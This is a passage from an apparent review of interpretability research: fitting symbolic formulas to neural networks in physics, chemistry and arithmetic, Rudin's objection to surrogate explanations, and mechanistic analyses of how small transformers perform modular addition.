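The search uses gradients. A function's gradient at a point is an arrow pointing in the direction in which the function rises fastest. For x² + y² it is (2x, 2y), which points directly away from the centre. Cubing the function multiplies the arrow by 3(x² + y²)², which changes only its length. Wetzel computes the network's gradients at many points, scales them all to length 1, and uses PySR's search engine to find a formula whose scaled gradients match. Matching gradients this way doesn't determine the cut-off, so the user has to fit it afterwards.

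Wetzel tried the method on six artificial tasks with known boundaries. In the first, the boundary was the ellipse x1² + 2·x2² = 1, and the search recovered x1² + 2·x2². The sixth task had the boundary

x1·x2 / D = 1, where D = (x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²

and the search returned x1·x2 − D. Wetzel treats this as a failure to learn the division. But x1·x2 / D is above 1 exactly when x1·x2 − D is above 0, so the two formulas classify every point alike.

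The ratio x1·x2/D and the difference x1·x2 − D are still not increasing functions of each other. If x1·x2 is 2 and D is 1, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 1. If x1·x2 is 30 and D is 20, the ratio falls to 1.5 while the difference rises to 10. So the verdicts alone are consistent with even more formulas than Wetzel's equivalence class contains. The network's output far from the boundary could narrow the choice, but Wetzel calls it an open question why a network should compute the right quantity there, since training does little to correct the output for points already on the right side of the boundary.

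### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Newton derived the orbits of the planets from one short law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers can recover that law from a network that predicts orbits almost perfectly. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stand still.

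The transformer outputs positions, so PySR had no force predictions to fit a formula to. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the transformer, continuing its training with the force on a planet as the new target. They began with the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The model predicted the force poorly at the remaining points.

For a larger test they fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then ran PySR on its predictions for other systems, five times, with a different sample of 1,000 points each time. The true law is that force is proportional to m1·m2 / r², where m1 and m2 are the two masses and r is the distance between them. PySR returned these:

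| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

None of these formulas contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance. The formulas for samples 2 and 5 always give values between 0.54 and 1, whereas the true force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

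As a control, Vafa and colleagues built a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from these estimates in all five samples, so its search was able to find the law.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules of thumb and behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. To support the first claim, they fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on masses, relative positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The second claim is harder to accept because, according to the paper's appendix, one fine-tuned model made the predictions for all five samples, and a single function can't follow five laws. More likely,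 its force predictions follow no short law, and PySR found a different poor approximation for each sample.

Some of the failure could also come from the fine-tuning, which changes the weights. PySR's formulas describe the retrained model and may reveal little about how the original predicted orbits. The original may have predicted them without using forces, since a planet's past positions determine its ellipse, and Kepler predicted orbits from ellipses before anyone had a law of gravitation. Or it may have represented forces in a way that this fine-tuning did not reveal.

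The control also had the advantage of receiving each planet's mass directly. The transformer could not work out the mass from the positions, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues tried to compensate by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Two other results suggest that the missing masses do not fully explain the transformer's errors. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that mass cancelled out, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move, and PySR still returned the wrong formula, m1 / e^r.

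Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random vector at the start of training, so the network had to learn which bins lie next to each other. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's coordinate from a weighted sum of the numbers in its trained vector, and reached an R² of about 0.86. The typical error, averaged over all bins, was about 11 times the distance from the Earth to the sun. They argue that a network with such imprecise positions cannot compute distances, let alone forces, although they allow that it might store positions in some non-linear way. The network must have some way to tell positions apart, because it predicts them so accurately.

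They then trained transformers on a simpler problem, with one planet, a fixed sun and coordinates left as continuous numbers. Given a long history of positions, the transformer fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. Given only the last two positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's force. So the failure is not a general property of transformers. But predicting the next position with Newton's law requires exactly two earlier positions, so limiting the network to two supplies part of the answer. Researchers do much the same when they recover force laws from networks designed around pairs of bodies.

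### Formulas for a language model's arithmetic

Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the answers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, without fine-tuning it. They gave it four tasks: adding two three-digit numbers, multiplying them, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counting the 1s in a string of six digits. They extracted the final number from each reply and ran PySR on the questions and answers.

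For addition, multiplication and temperature conversion, the correct equation was on the Pareto front, but PySR selected a longer one each time. For multiplication it chose

x1 × (x0 + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin(x0)))

For 484 × 726, this formula gives about 351,219, while the correct product is 351,384. Such a formula can fit better than the correct equation because PySR was fitting Llama's answers, including the wrong ones. By default, PySR selects only from equations whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest, so the correct equation is excluded once a longer one removes more than a third of its remaining error.

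Tan and colleagues take the results as evidence that Llama mostly gets these tasks right, with some systematic errors. It is plausible that Llama is mostly right, since such simple correct equations are on the front. The extra terms are weaker evidence of systematic errors. The sine of a three-digit number has no obvious role in multiplication, and the fraction becomes very large whenever 31.3 sin(x0) is close to 1.66, which lets it fit a few large mistakes scattered among the data. If the errors are systematic, the formula should also predict Llama's mistakes on new pairs of numbers.

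For counting, the correct sum did not appear on the front. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to proofs that transformers of limited precision cannot count exactly in strings of arbitrary length. But the strings here had only six digits, so a table could list the answers for all 64. None of the formulas shows how Llama computes its answers internally. Its replies often included written working, so each formula summarises a whole chain of text rather than a single pass through the network.

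### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin opposes using surrogates to explain high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and the person concerned can't tell whether theirs is one of them. She wants organisations to start with a model that people can read.

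A surrogate can match the original model on every input. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, discussed above, gives one example, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes another. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest or set of boosted trees can be converted into the smallest single tree that behaves identically. But even that tree may be far too large to read. Rudin's argument still holds for short surrogates, which are the ones people would want to use.

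A surrogate can include estimates of where it is unreliable. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about decision trees, describes surrogates with a separate fidelity for each leaf, the end point where the tree gives its verdict. This fidelity is the estimated probability that the original model agrees with the verdict there. A tree with 94 per cent fidelity overall might have 99 per cent at one leaf and 70 per cent at another, and a loan applicant at the second leaf would know to treat the surrogate's verdict with caution. Each leaf's fidelity is still an average over everyone who reaches it.

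Whether a readable model can replace the original depends on the task. In the stroke data of Liu and Yang, logistic regression could have replaced the neural networks without losing accuracy. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Logistic regression scored 79.4 per cent on both outcomes, and the neural networks scored 79.1 and 78.9 per cent. In the older experiments of Craven and Shavlik, the networks beat C4.5 by 3 to 13.5 points. Modern methods for fitting trees and rule lists might narrow that gap.

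TREPAN also narrowed the accuracy gap between trees and networks. On heart disease, its tree was 10.8 points more accurate than the C4.5 tree and 2.7 points less accurate than the network. A hospital could discard the network and use TREPAN's tree to make the predictions. Rudin's objection would then no longer apply, because the tree would be the model in use and would not have to match another one. Distillation can therefore produce the kind of readable model she recommends.

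Regulators and outside researchers often have no say in which model an organisation uses. For them, an imperfect description may be better than none, provided they can check it. GPT-6 Astra, working only from queries, found the planted flaw in 69 of Liu and Yang's 72 audits of flawed models. It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check against the models, 60 per cent failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of those failures concerned real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. An auditor can detect such errors by running the model on the cases in question, but a patient or defendant who receives only the explanation has no way to do so.

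## Fitting formulas to the parts of scientific networks

PySR could not recover the law of gravitation from Vafa and colleagues' orbit transformer, which had no separate part for calculating forces. Physicists have had more success when one part of a network has to calculate something like a force and they fit a formula to that part alone.

### From messages to force laws

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, developed the method on simulations of four or eight particles that push and pull on each other. They trained a graph network, which applies the same small networks to every particle and every pair of particles. It works like this:

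1. For each pair, an edge function takes the properties of both particles, such as position, mass and charge, and returns a list of numbers called a message.
2. The network adds up all the messages that arrive at a particle.
3. A node function takes this sum, together with the particle's own properties, and returns the particle's acceleration.
4. Training adjusts both functions until the accelerations match the simulation. Nothing in the training data shows what a message should contain.
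5. The researchers record the inputs and outputs of the trained edge function and fit a formula to them. They mostly used eureqa, an older program that works much like PySR.

This design resembles Newtonian mechanics, where a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. But a message of 100 numbers can contain much more than a force, so Cranmer and colleagues tried three ways of limiting the messages. A "bottleneck" network had only two or three numbers per message, to match the dimensions of the simulated space. An "L1" network kept all 100, but training penalised their absolute size, which pushes most of them to zero. A "KL" network made each message partly random, and training penalised messages for differing from pure noise.

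There is a short argument for why a narrow message should amount to a force. Ignore mass, and suppose the network is right for any number of particles. When a particle has one neighbour, the node function N turns the message e1 into the force f1. When it has two, N receives e1 + e2 and has to return f1 + f2. Therefore

N(e1 + e2) = N(e1) + N(e2)

so N must be linear. If messages have as many components as forces, N can also be reversed, and every message is then a linear transformation of the force, which may be rotated, stretched or skewed. With 100 numbers N cannot be reversed, because a message can also contain things that N ignores.

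To test this, Cranmer and colleagues fitted the most variable message components as weighted sums of the true force components. The table gives the R² of each fit, with a tick where PySR then recovered the force law.

| Force law | Standard (100 numbers) | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
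| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
| Spring, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
| Spring, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

A network's accuracy did not indicate whether its messages represented forces. For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network had a slightly lower prediction error than the bottleneck network (0.94 against 0.99), yet its main message components had almost no linear relation to the force.

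One of the successes shows what a transformed force looks like. The particles were joined by springs of natural length 1 in two dimensions. With Δx and Δy for the displacement between two particles and r for their distance, eureqa returned

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

which is very nearly (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)(1 − 1/r). The true force has a horizontal part proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and a vertical part proportional to Δy(1 − 1/r). The message component is a mixture of the two, in the proportion 0.60 to 1.37.

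In one failed case, the standard network with the 1/r law in three dimensions, the formula switched between two constants depending on the sign of Δz and otherwise ignored direction. In another, the KL network with springs in three dimensions, eureqa returned 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which leaves out the distance. PySR's run on the same case counts as a success in the table, so the outcome can depend on the search as well as on the network. Cranmer and colleagues give no general rule for when the method works.

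Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four force laws. Their formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² laws lacked the mass of the receiving particle. The force depends on that mass, but the mass cancels out of the acceleration. The edge function, although designed to calculate forces, had apparently calculated accelerations, leaving little for the node function to calculate. For charges, the receiver's mass does not cancel. One of their formulas for that case contained the product of the charges but no mass, so the node function probably divided by the mass.

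A bottleneck network works only if its designer knows how many numbers are needed to describe a force. Tan and colleagues instead started with wide messages and pruned them during training by switching off the components that varied least. This gave the correct form for all eight message components they examined, sometimes with a small flaw such as a stray constant. The bottleneck network also got all eight right, the L1 network six, and the KL and standard networks four each. Tan and colleagues say pruning does not require knowing the dimension in advance. However, their appendix describes pruning the messages until their dimension matches the system's, which seems to require knowing it.

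### Why splitting the problem helps

Cranmer and colleagues use an example to show why it is difficult to run symbolic regression directly on the particle data. The example has 100 time points, with five variables at each. An inner function turns each time point into one number by adding the exponential of one variable to the cosine of twice another. An outer function adds up the 100 numbers and squares the total.

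A direct search has to find the inner and outer functions together, because the right inner function still fits badly when combined with the wrong outer one. With N candidates for each, there are N² combinations to test. A trained network with the same two-part structure supplies the intermediate numbers missing from the data, so a program can search for each function separately and test only 2N candidates. If N is a billion and the program tests a million candidates per second, the separate searches would take about 33 minutes in total, and the joint search about 32,000 years.

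These times are only illustrative, because real programs do not try every candidate. Direct search did fail in practice, however. When Cranmer and colleagues gave eureqa the raw data for six particles, it returned a formula for the acceleration of particle 2 that contained neither that particle's position nor any mass. The comparison with fitting the messages may be somewhat unfair, because eureqa received ready-made distances for that task.

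The saving also depends on choosing the right split. Messages between pairs of particles suit forces that act between pairs, but they might not suit a law that involves three particles at once. In that case, the formula for a message could be wrong even if it is short.

### A new formula for dark matter

All of these force laws were known beforehand. To try the method on an unknown relationship, Cranmer and colleagues used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. The network had to predict each halo's overdensity, meaning how far the density of matter there exceeds the average, from the properties of the halo and its neighbours. L1 training left only one active number in each message. Combining the formulas for the edge and node functions gave

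overdensity of halo i = C1 + e_i / (C2 + C3·M_i)

e_i = sum over neighbours j of (C4 + M_j) / (C5 + (C6·d_ij)^C7)

where M is a halo's mass, d_ij is the distance between two halos, and C1 to C7 are constants. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

Cranmer and colleagues consider the formula physically sensible because nearer halos have more influence. However, the fitted value of C7 is 20.3, so doubling the distance multiplies the term (C6·d_ij)^C7 by about 1.3 million. Neighbours therefore count almost equally up to a certain distance and hardly at all beyond it. The hand-designed formula has a similar cut-off, at 20 distance units. The formulas differ more clearly in how they use the halo's own mass, since the new formula divides by a term containing it and the hand-designed formula multiplies by such a term.

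They also repeated the training without the densest 20 per cent of halos and obtained a formula of the same form. On the halos used for training, the network's average error was 0.0634 and the formula's was 0.0811. On the withheld halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's to 0.0892. This is a single test on one simulation, but it suggests that the network had fitted details that did not carry over to denser regions.

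### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the real solar system. They took the motions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's HORIZONS service, using 30 years for training and three for validation. The data did not include the masses, so they fitted one number per body in place of its mass while training the network's weights.

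PySR tested over 100 million equations and selected

force = −G·M1·M2·**r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the two bodies, r is its length, and G is a fitted constant close to the true one. This is Newton's law of gravitation. The fitted masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. Lemos and colleagues then put the formula in place of the edge function and fitted the masses again, which reduced the error to 1.6 per cent. The masses of bodies that barely affect their neighbours, such as Mercury, remained the least certain.

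Much of the physics was built into the network. It divided the total force on each body by that body's adjustable number, following Newton's second law. It calculated one force per pair and reversed it for the other body, following his third law. It received only relative positions, and random rotations during training trained it to treat all directions alike. Distances were entered as logarithms, and PySR could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The method mainly had to find how the force depends on the distance and the two masses. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery was possible only with such assumptions, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without any.

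So the experiment shows that a network with the right structure can yield a correct law when the masses are unknown and the forces in one system differ enormously in size, but not that a network can find the laws of mechanics unaided. The evidence comes from a small circle of researchers, since Miles Cranmer, who wrote PySR, is an author of all three papers discussed so far in this section.

### Ten data points and a known equation

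Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to physics-informed networks. Training penalises such a network both for fitting the data poorly and for violating a differential equation that the researchers supply. They trained one network, with only ten data points, on each of three problems: heat spreading along a rod, a wave on a string, and a spring whose swings die away. They then sampled 5,000 points from each trained network and ran PySR on those points.

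| Problem | True solution (constants rounded) | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Damped spring | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The match is less surprising given what the training included. For heat and waves, it included the form of the equation and the initial and boundary conditions, so the data had to determine only one constant. For the spring, the researchers had written both constants into the training, and the damping rate of 2 follows from them by simple arithmetic. PySR therefore turned a network's numerical solution of a known equation into a formula, rather than discovering a physical law. This could be useful for equations that people can solve only numerically.

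### Wrong equations, better predictions

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a network on data from the Lorenz system without supplying the equations. The Lorenz system is a set of three short equations whose solutions are chaotic, so small differences grow quickly. The researchers simulated one long trajectory and mixed its three variables into ten observed signals. The network compressed these signals into three numbers, used a small MLP to predict how fast the numbers would change, and converted the result back into ten signals. The compression and conversion were both linear, so any nonlinear behaviour had to come from the MLP. PySR then fitted three formulas to the MLP.

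The formulas differ from the Lorenz equations. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's coordinates, which are arbitrary mixtures of the original variables, and partly to errors in the MLP. The coordinates cannot explain all of the difference, because two of the formulas contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations multiply at most two variables together, and a linear change of coordinates cannot alter that.

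On the unused half of the original trajectory, replacing the MLP with the formulas raised the mean squared error from 8.18 to 15.65. Both errors are tiny compared with the variance of 8,631. But on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the formulas did substantially better than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the MLP had learned piecemeal rules that suited one trajectory. Some of the new trajectories may also have started in regions that the training data never reached, where a ReLU network can only continue in straight lines while a polynomial keeps its curvature.

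### Materials and machines

In particle physics, researchers knew roughly how to divide up the network. In chemistry this is often unclear, so *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (Yao, Reuter and Xu, 2026) uses a program to search for a suitable graph network. It then fits formulas to the network's parts and prunes them into one short formula, which keeps operations such as averaging over an atom's neighbours.

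A formula using only two quantities predicted the band gap (the energy an electron needs to move freely through a crystal) of a strained crystal used in solar-cell research, with a typical error of 0.016 electronvolts. One quantity reflects the lengths of the bonds around an atom and the other their tilt, and both come from the most extreme atoms in the crystal instead of the average atom. For the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves in water, the short formula had an error of 1.81 kilocalories per mole, only slightly lower than the 1.87 for a formula from direct symbolic regression on standard chemical descriptors.

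The hardest task was to predict how strongly large molecules bind to metal surfaces. Compressing the model to two quantities raised the error from 0.21 to 0.66 electronvolts, about the same as direct regression with four quantities (0.69). With 30 quantities the error fell to 0.47, but most people would not consider that formula short. Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with a molecule for which the two-quantity formula is off by only 0.07 electronvolts and direct regression by 0.96. That example is not typical. Their formula was closer than direct regression in 231 of 471 cases (49%) for molecules bound at two points, and in 56 of 88 (64%) for molecules bound at more than two.

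These errors were measured, but the design advice that Yao and colleagues derive from the formulas is still hypothetical. For example, they suggest that spreading oxygen-containing groups across a growing molecule would help it dissolve, but they did not test this in a laboratory. Their system in which a language model would suggest terms for the search and interpret the resulting formulas is also only a proposal.

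Engineers face a similar problem when they model machines with friction. If one network learns the energy-conserving forces and another learns the friction, the friction network may also learn part of the gravitational force, and a formula fitted to it would then describe a mixture of friction and gravity. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) prevent this by designing a friction term that always removes energy from a moving machine and vanishes when the machine is at rest. Gravity also acts on a motionless robot arm, so the network has to represent it in the other part. They fitted formulas to the parts of a network trained on a real industrial robot with six joints, and report that the formulas stayed highly accurate and took less computing time. Because the network's design cannot represent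 friction that depends on past motion, the formulas cannot represent it either.

### The world or the network

A formula that predicts the data better than the network it came from cannot be an exact description of that network. On the withheld dark-matter halos, the network's average error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.0892, so their predictions must have differed by at least 0.053 on average. A cosmologist would prefer the formula for its lower error. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the network behaves in dense regions, because it does not reproduce most of the network's failure there.

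These formulas explain something about the networks. The close match between messages and forces was found in the network's internal activity, and comparing final outputs could not have revealed it. Replacing the Lorenz network's MLP with formulas directly tested the MLP's role, at least on familiar data, and the network still predicted well. But a formula for an edge function describes only what the function computes, and it remains unknown how the function's two layers of 300 neurons compute it.

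Refitting a formula's constants makes it describe the world more closely and the network less closely. Lemos and colleagues tested Newton's formula with the masses the network had learned and with refitted masses. With the learned masses, the formula contains some of the network's mistakes, but it still predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did. With the refitted masses, it predicted them about as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses, and it was then a theory of the solar system. Neither version explains why the network's predictions drifted away from the true positions after several months.

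## Recovering the algorithm inside small trained networks

A formula can describe what one part of a network computes without showing how the neurons in that part compute it. Researchers have come closest to explaining this fully in small networks trained on exact tasks such as adding, counting or sorting. For these tasks, the right answer to every input is known and there are often several textbook methods for finding it, so researchers can ask which method, if any, a network has learned.

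### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. The transformer receives two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

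The trained network works like this:

1. It turns a into the values cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, and does the same with b. The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these values into the cosine and sine for a + b, using school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar rule for the sine.
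3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c and give it the score

   score(c) = sum over k of α_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

   where α_k is the weight of frequency k.
4. The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

If a = 100, b = 50 and c = 37, then a + b − c is 113, so every cosine's angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1, its maximum. The network needs no separate step to check whether the sum has passed 113, because the cosines repeat every 113.

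One frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong answers. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer 37 scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies and equal weights, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores 1.4, because the waves all peak at 37 and partly cancel at 45.

The one-line program (a + b) mod 113 gives the same answers as the network, so only evidence from inside the network can show that it uses waves to compute them.

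### Replacing and removing parts

The score formula, with five fitted weights, explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores (113 for each pair). Nanda and colleagues then tested the individual steps by changing the network.

Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged but raised the loss, which also penalises low confidence in the right answer, by 3 per cent.

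They also removed frequencies from the output scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. The output weights read the neurons' activity almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. In another test, keeping only those directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 candidates the same probability.

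This is strong evidence that the network depends on the five waves and on little else. The improvements also show that the network differs slightly from the description, since overwriting an exact match would change nothing. The difference hardly matters here because the original loss was only 0.00000024. The other 79 neurons fit a single-frequency formula less well, and Nanda and colleagues did not overwrite them in the test.

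Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues explain the network's delayed jump in accuracy, known as grokking. The network soon memorised its training pairs but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers measured how well the network would do at each stage with only the five final frequencies, and how much worse it would do without them. They found that the wave mechanism had been growing since about pass 1,400, and that the jump came later, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

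Analyzing one small network trained on one task took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues say larger models would need automated methods.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks solve the same problem differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, called the Clock because it adds angles as a clock hand does. The Clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, and attention can do this. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network whose attention heads always give every token the same weight, and it learned the task with a different method, called the Pizza.

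The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it then finds the point halfway between a and b. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. So does the point halfway between 12 and 4, while the point halfway between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Each of these pairs adds up to 4 on the clock, and their halfway points all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the halfway point. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

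The method breaks down when a and b are opposite each other. The halfway point between 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the one between 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The scores reflect this weakness. Writing w for 2πk/59, the two methods give a candidate c these scores for each frequency:

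Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both give the right answer the highest score, but the Pizza's score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. The Pizza network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. With only one circle left in place, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. The Clock network got every sum right with three.

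When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. So a formula for the wrong method can fit fairly well, and someone who had never thought of the Pizza method might have attributed the remaining 25 per cent to noise.

They then gradually varied the strength of attention between the two designs. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock within a narrow range of strengths, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks near the boundary may mix the two methods.

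Many networks did not recognisably do either. By a strict test, 34 per cent of the trained one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. The circle-based explanations of modular addition therefore cover a minority of the networks in this study.

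### One algorithm or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

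The Chinese remainder theorem helps only when the modulus splits into smaller coprime factors, as 91 = 7 × 13 does, so it doesn't help with a prime such as 59. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each neuron is active for a group of possible answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Different frequencies group the answers differently, and the right answer is the one that best fits all the active groups.

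This takes few frequencies, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For sums modulo 113, McCracken and colleagues' theorem implies that six randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer, which scores 6, beats every other by more than 0.6. Real networks learn similar numbers of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with simple waves in MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, and the networks stayed accurate in most settings. In transformers, the layers after the first needed waves of a + b as well as separate waves of a and b.

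They found no explanation for why an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding table learns every possible frequency (56 for a modulus of 113). Adding another layer or an embedding table reduces the number to a handful.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock and Pizza networks do not have distinct circuits. They treat all the neurons that share a representation as one object and compare the shapes of these objects across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that both kinds of network use the same algorithm, with geometrically equivalent representations.

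This dispute is partly about how much detail an algorithm should include. McCracken and colleagues accept that the low-level computations can differ, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store their intermediate results differently. Any description that fits both Clock and Pizza networks must leave out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, since the Clock's scores lack it. Leaving it out is reasonable when the goal is to find what small networks have in common, but the factor is needed to predict which sums a Pizza network will be least confident about.

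A network's method can also seem to have no short description when it is analysed in the wrong mathematical terms. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of waves. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7, the same as the remainder of 12. In waves defined on the exponents, the network's number vectors are sparse again, and its method turns out to be addition.

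### From a recurrent network to Python

People did all of this analysis by hand. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate it for recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. One small network computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current item, and another computes the output from the hidden state. Their method, MIPS, turns such a network into a Python program in four stages.

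1. It looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs the task with 100 per cent accuracy.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing the behaviour. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, and MIPS picks a tidy one, rounding any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It runs the network and examines the hidden states. If they fall into tight clusters, the network is acting as a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. MIPS labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers and writes the rules as a table.
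4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and inserts them in a Python loop.

Adding two binary numbers shows the result. The hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. One bit is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry. For the next digits s and t, the program computes

digit = carry XOR s XOR t

next carry = 1 if carry + s + t is more than 1, otherwise 0

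where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. This is the column-by-column addition that children learn, in base 2. The program was simple enough for Michaud and colleagues to prove that it adds binary numbers correctly, including numbers outside the test data.

The simplifying stage can make a program easier to understand even when it doesn't make it shorter. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, MIPS produced a program that stores five numbers and sums them. Without simplification, it produced a program that was also correct, with five variables and about as many lines, but the variables had starting values such as 198 and 483 and were updated by adding and subtracting one another. Judged by line count, the two programs are about equally readable, but hardly anyone would recognise what the second one does.

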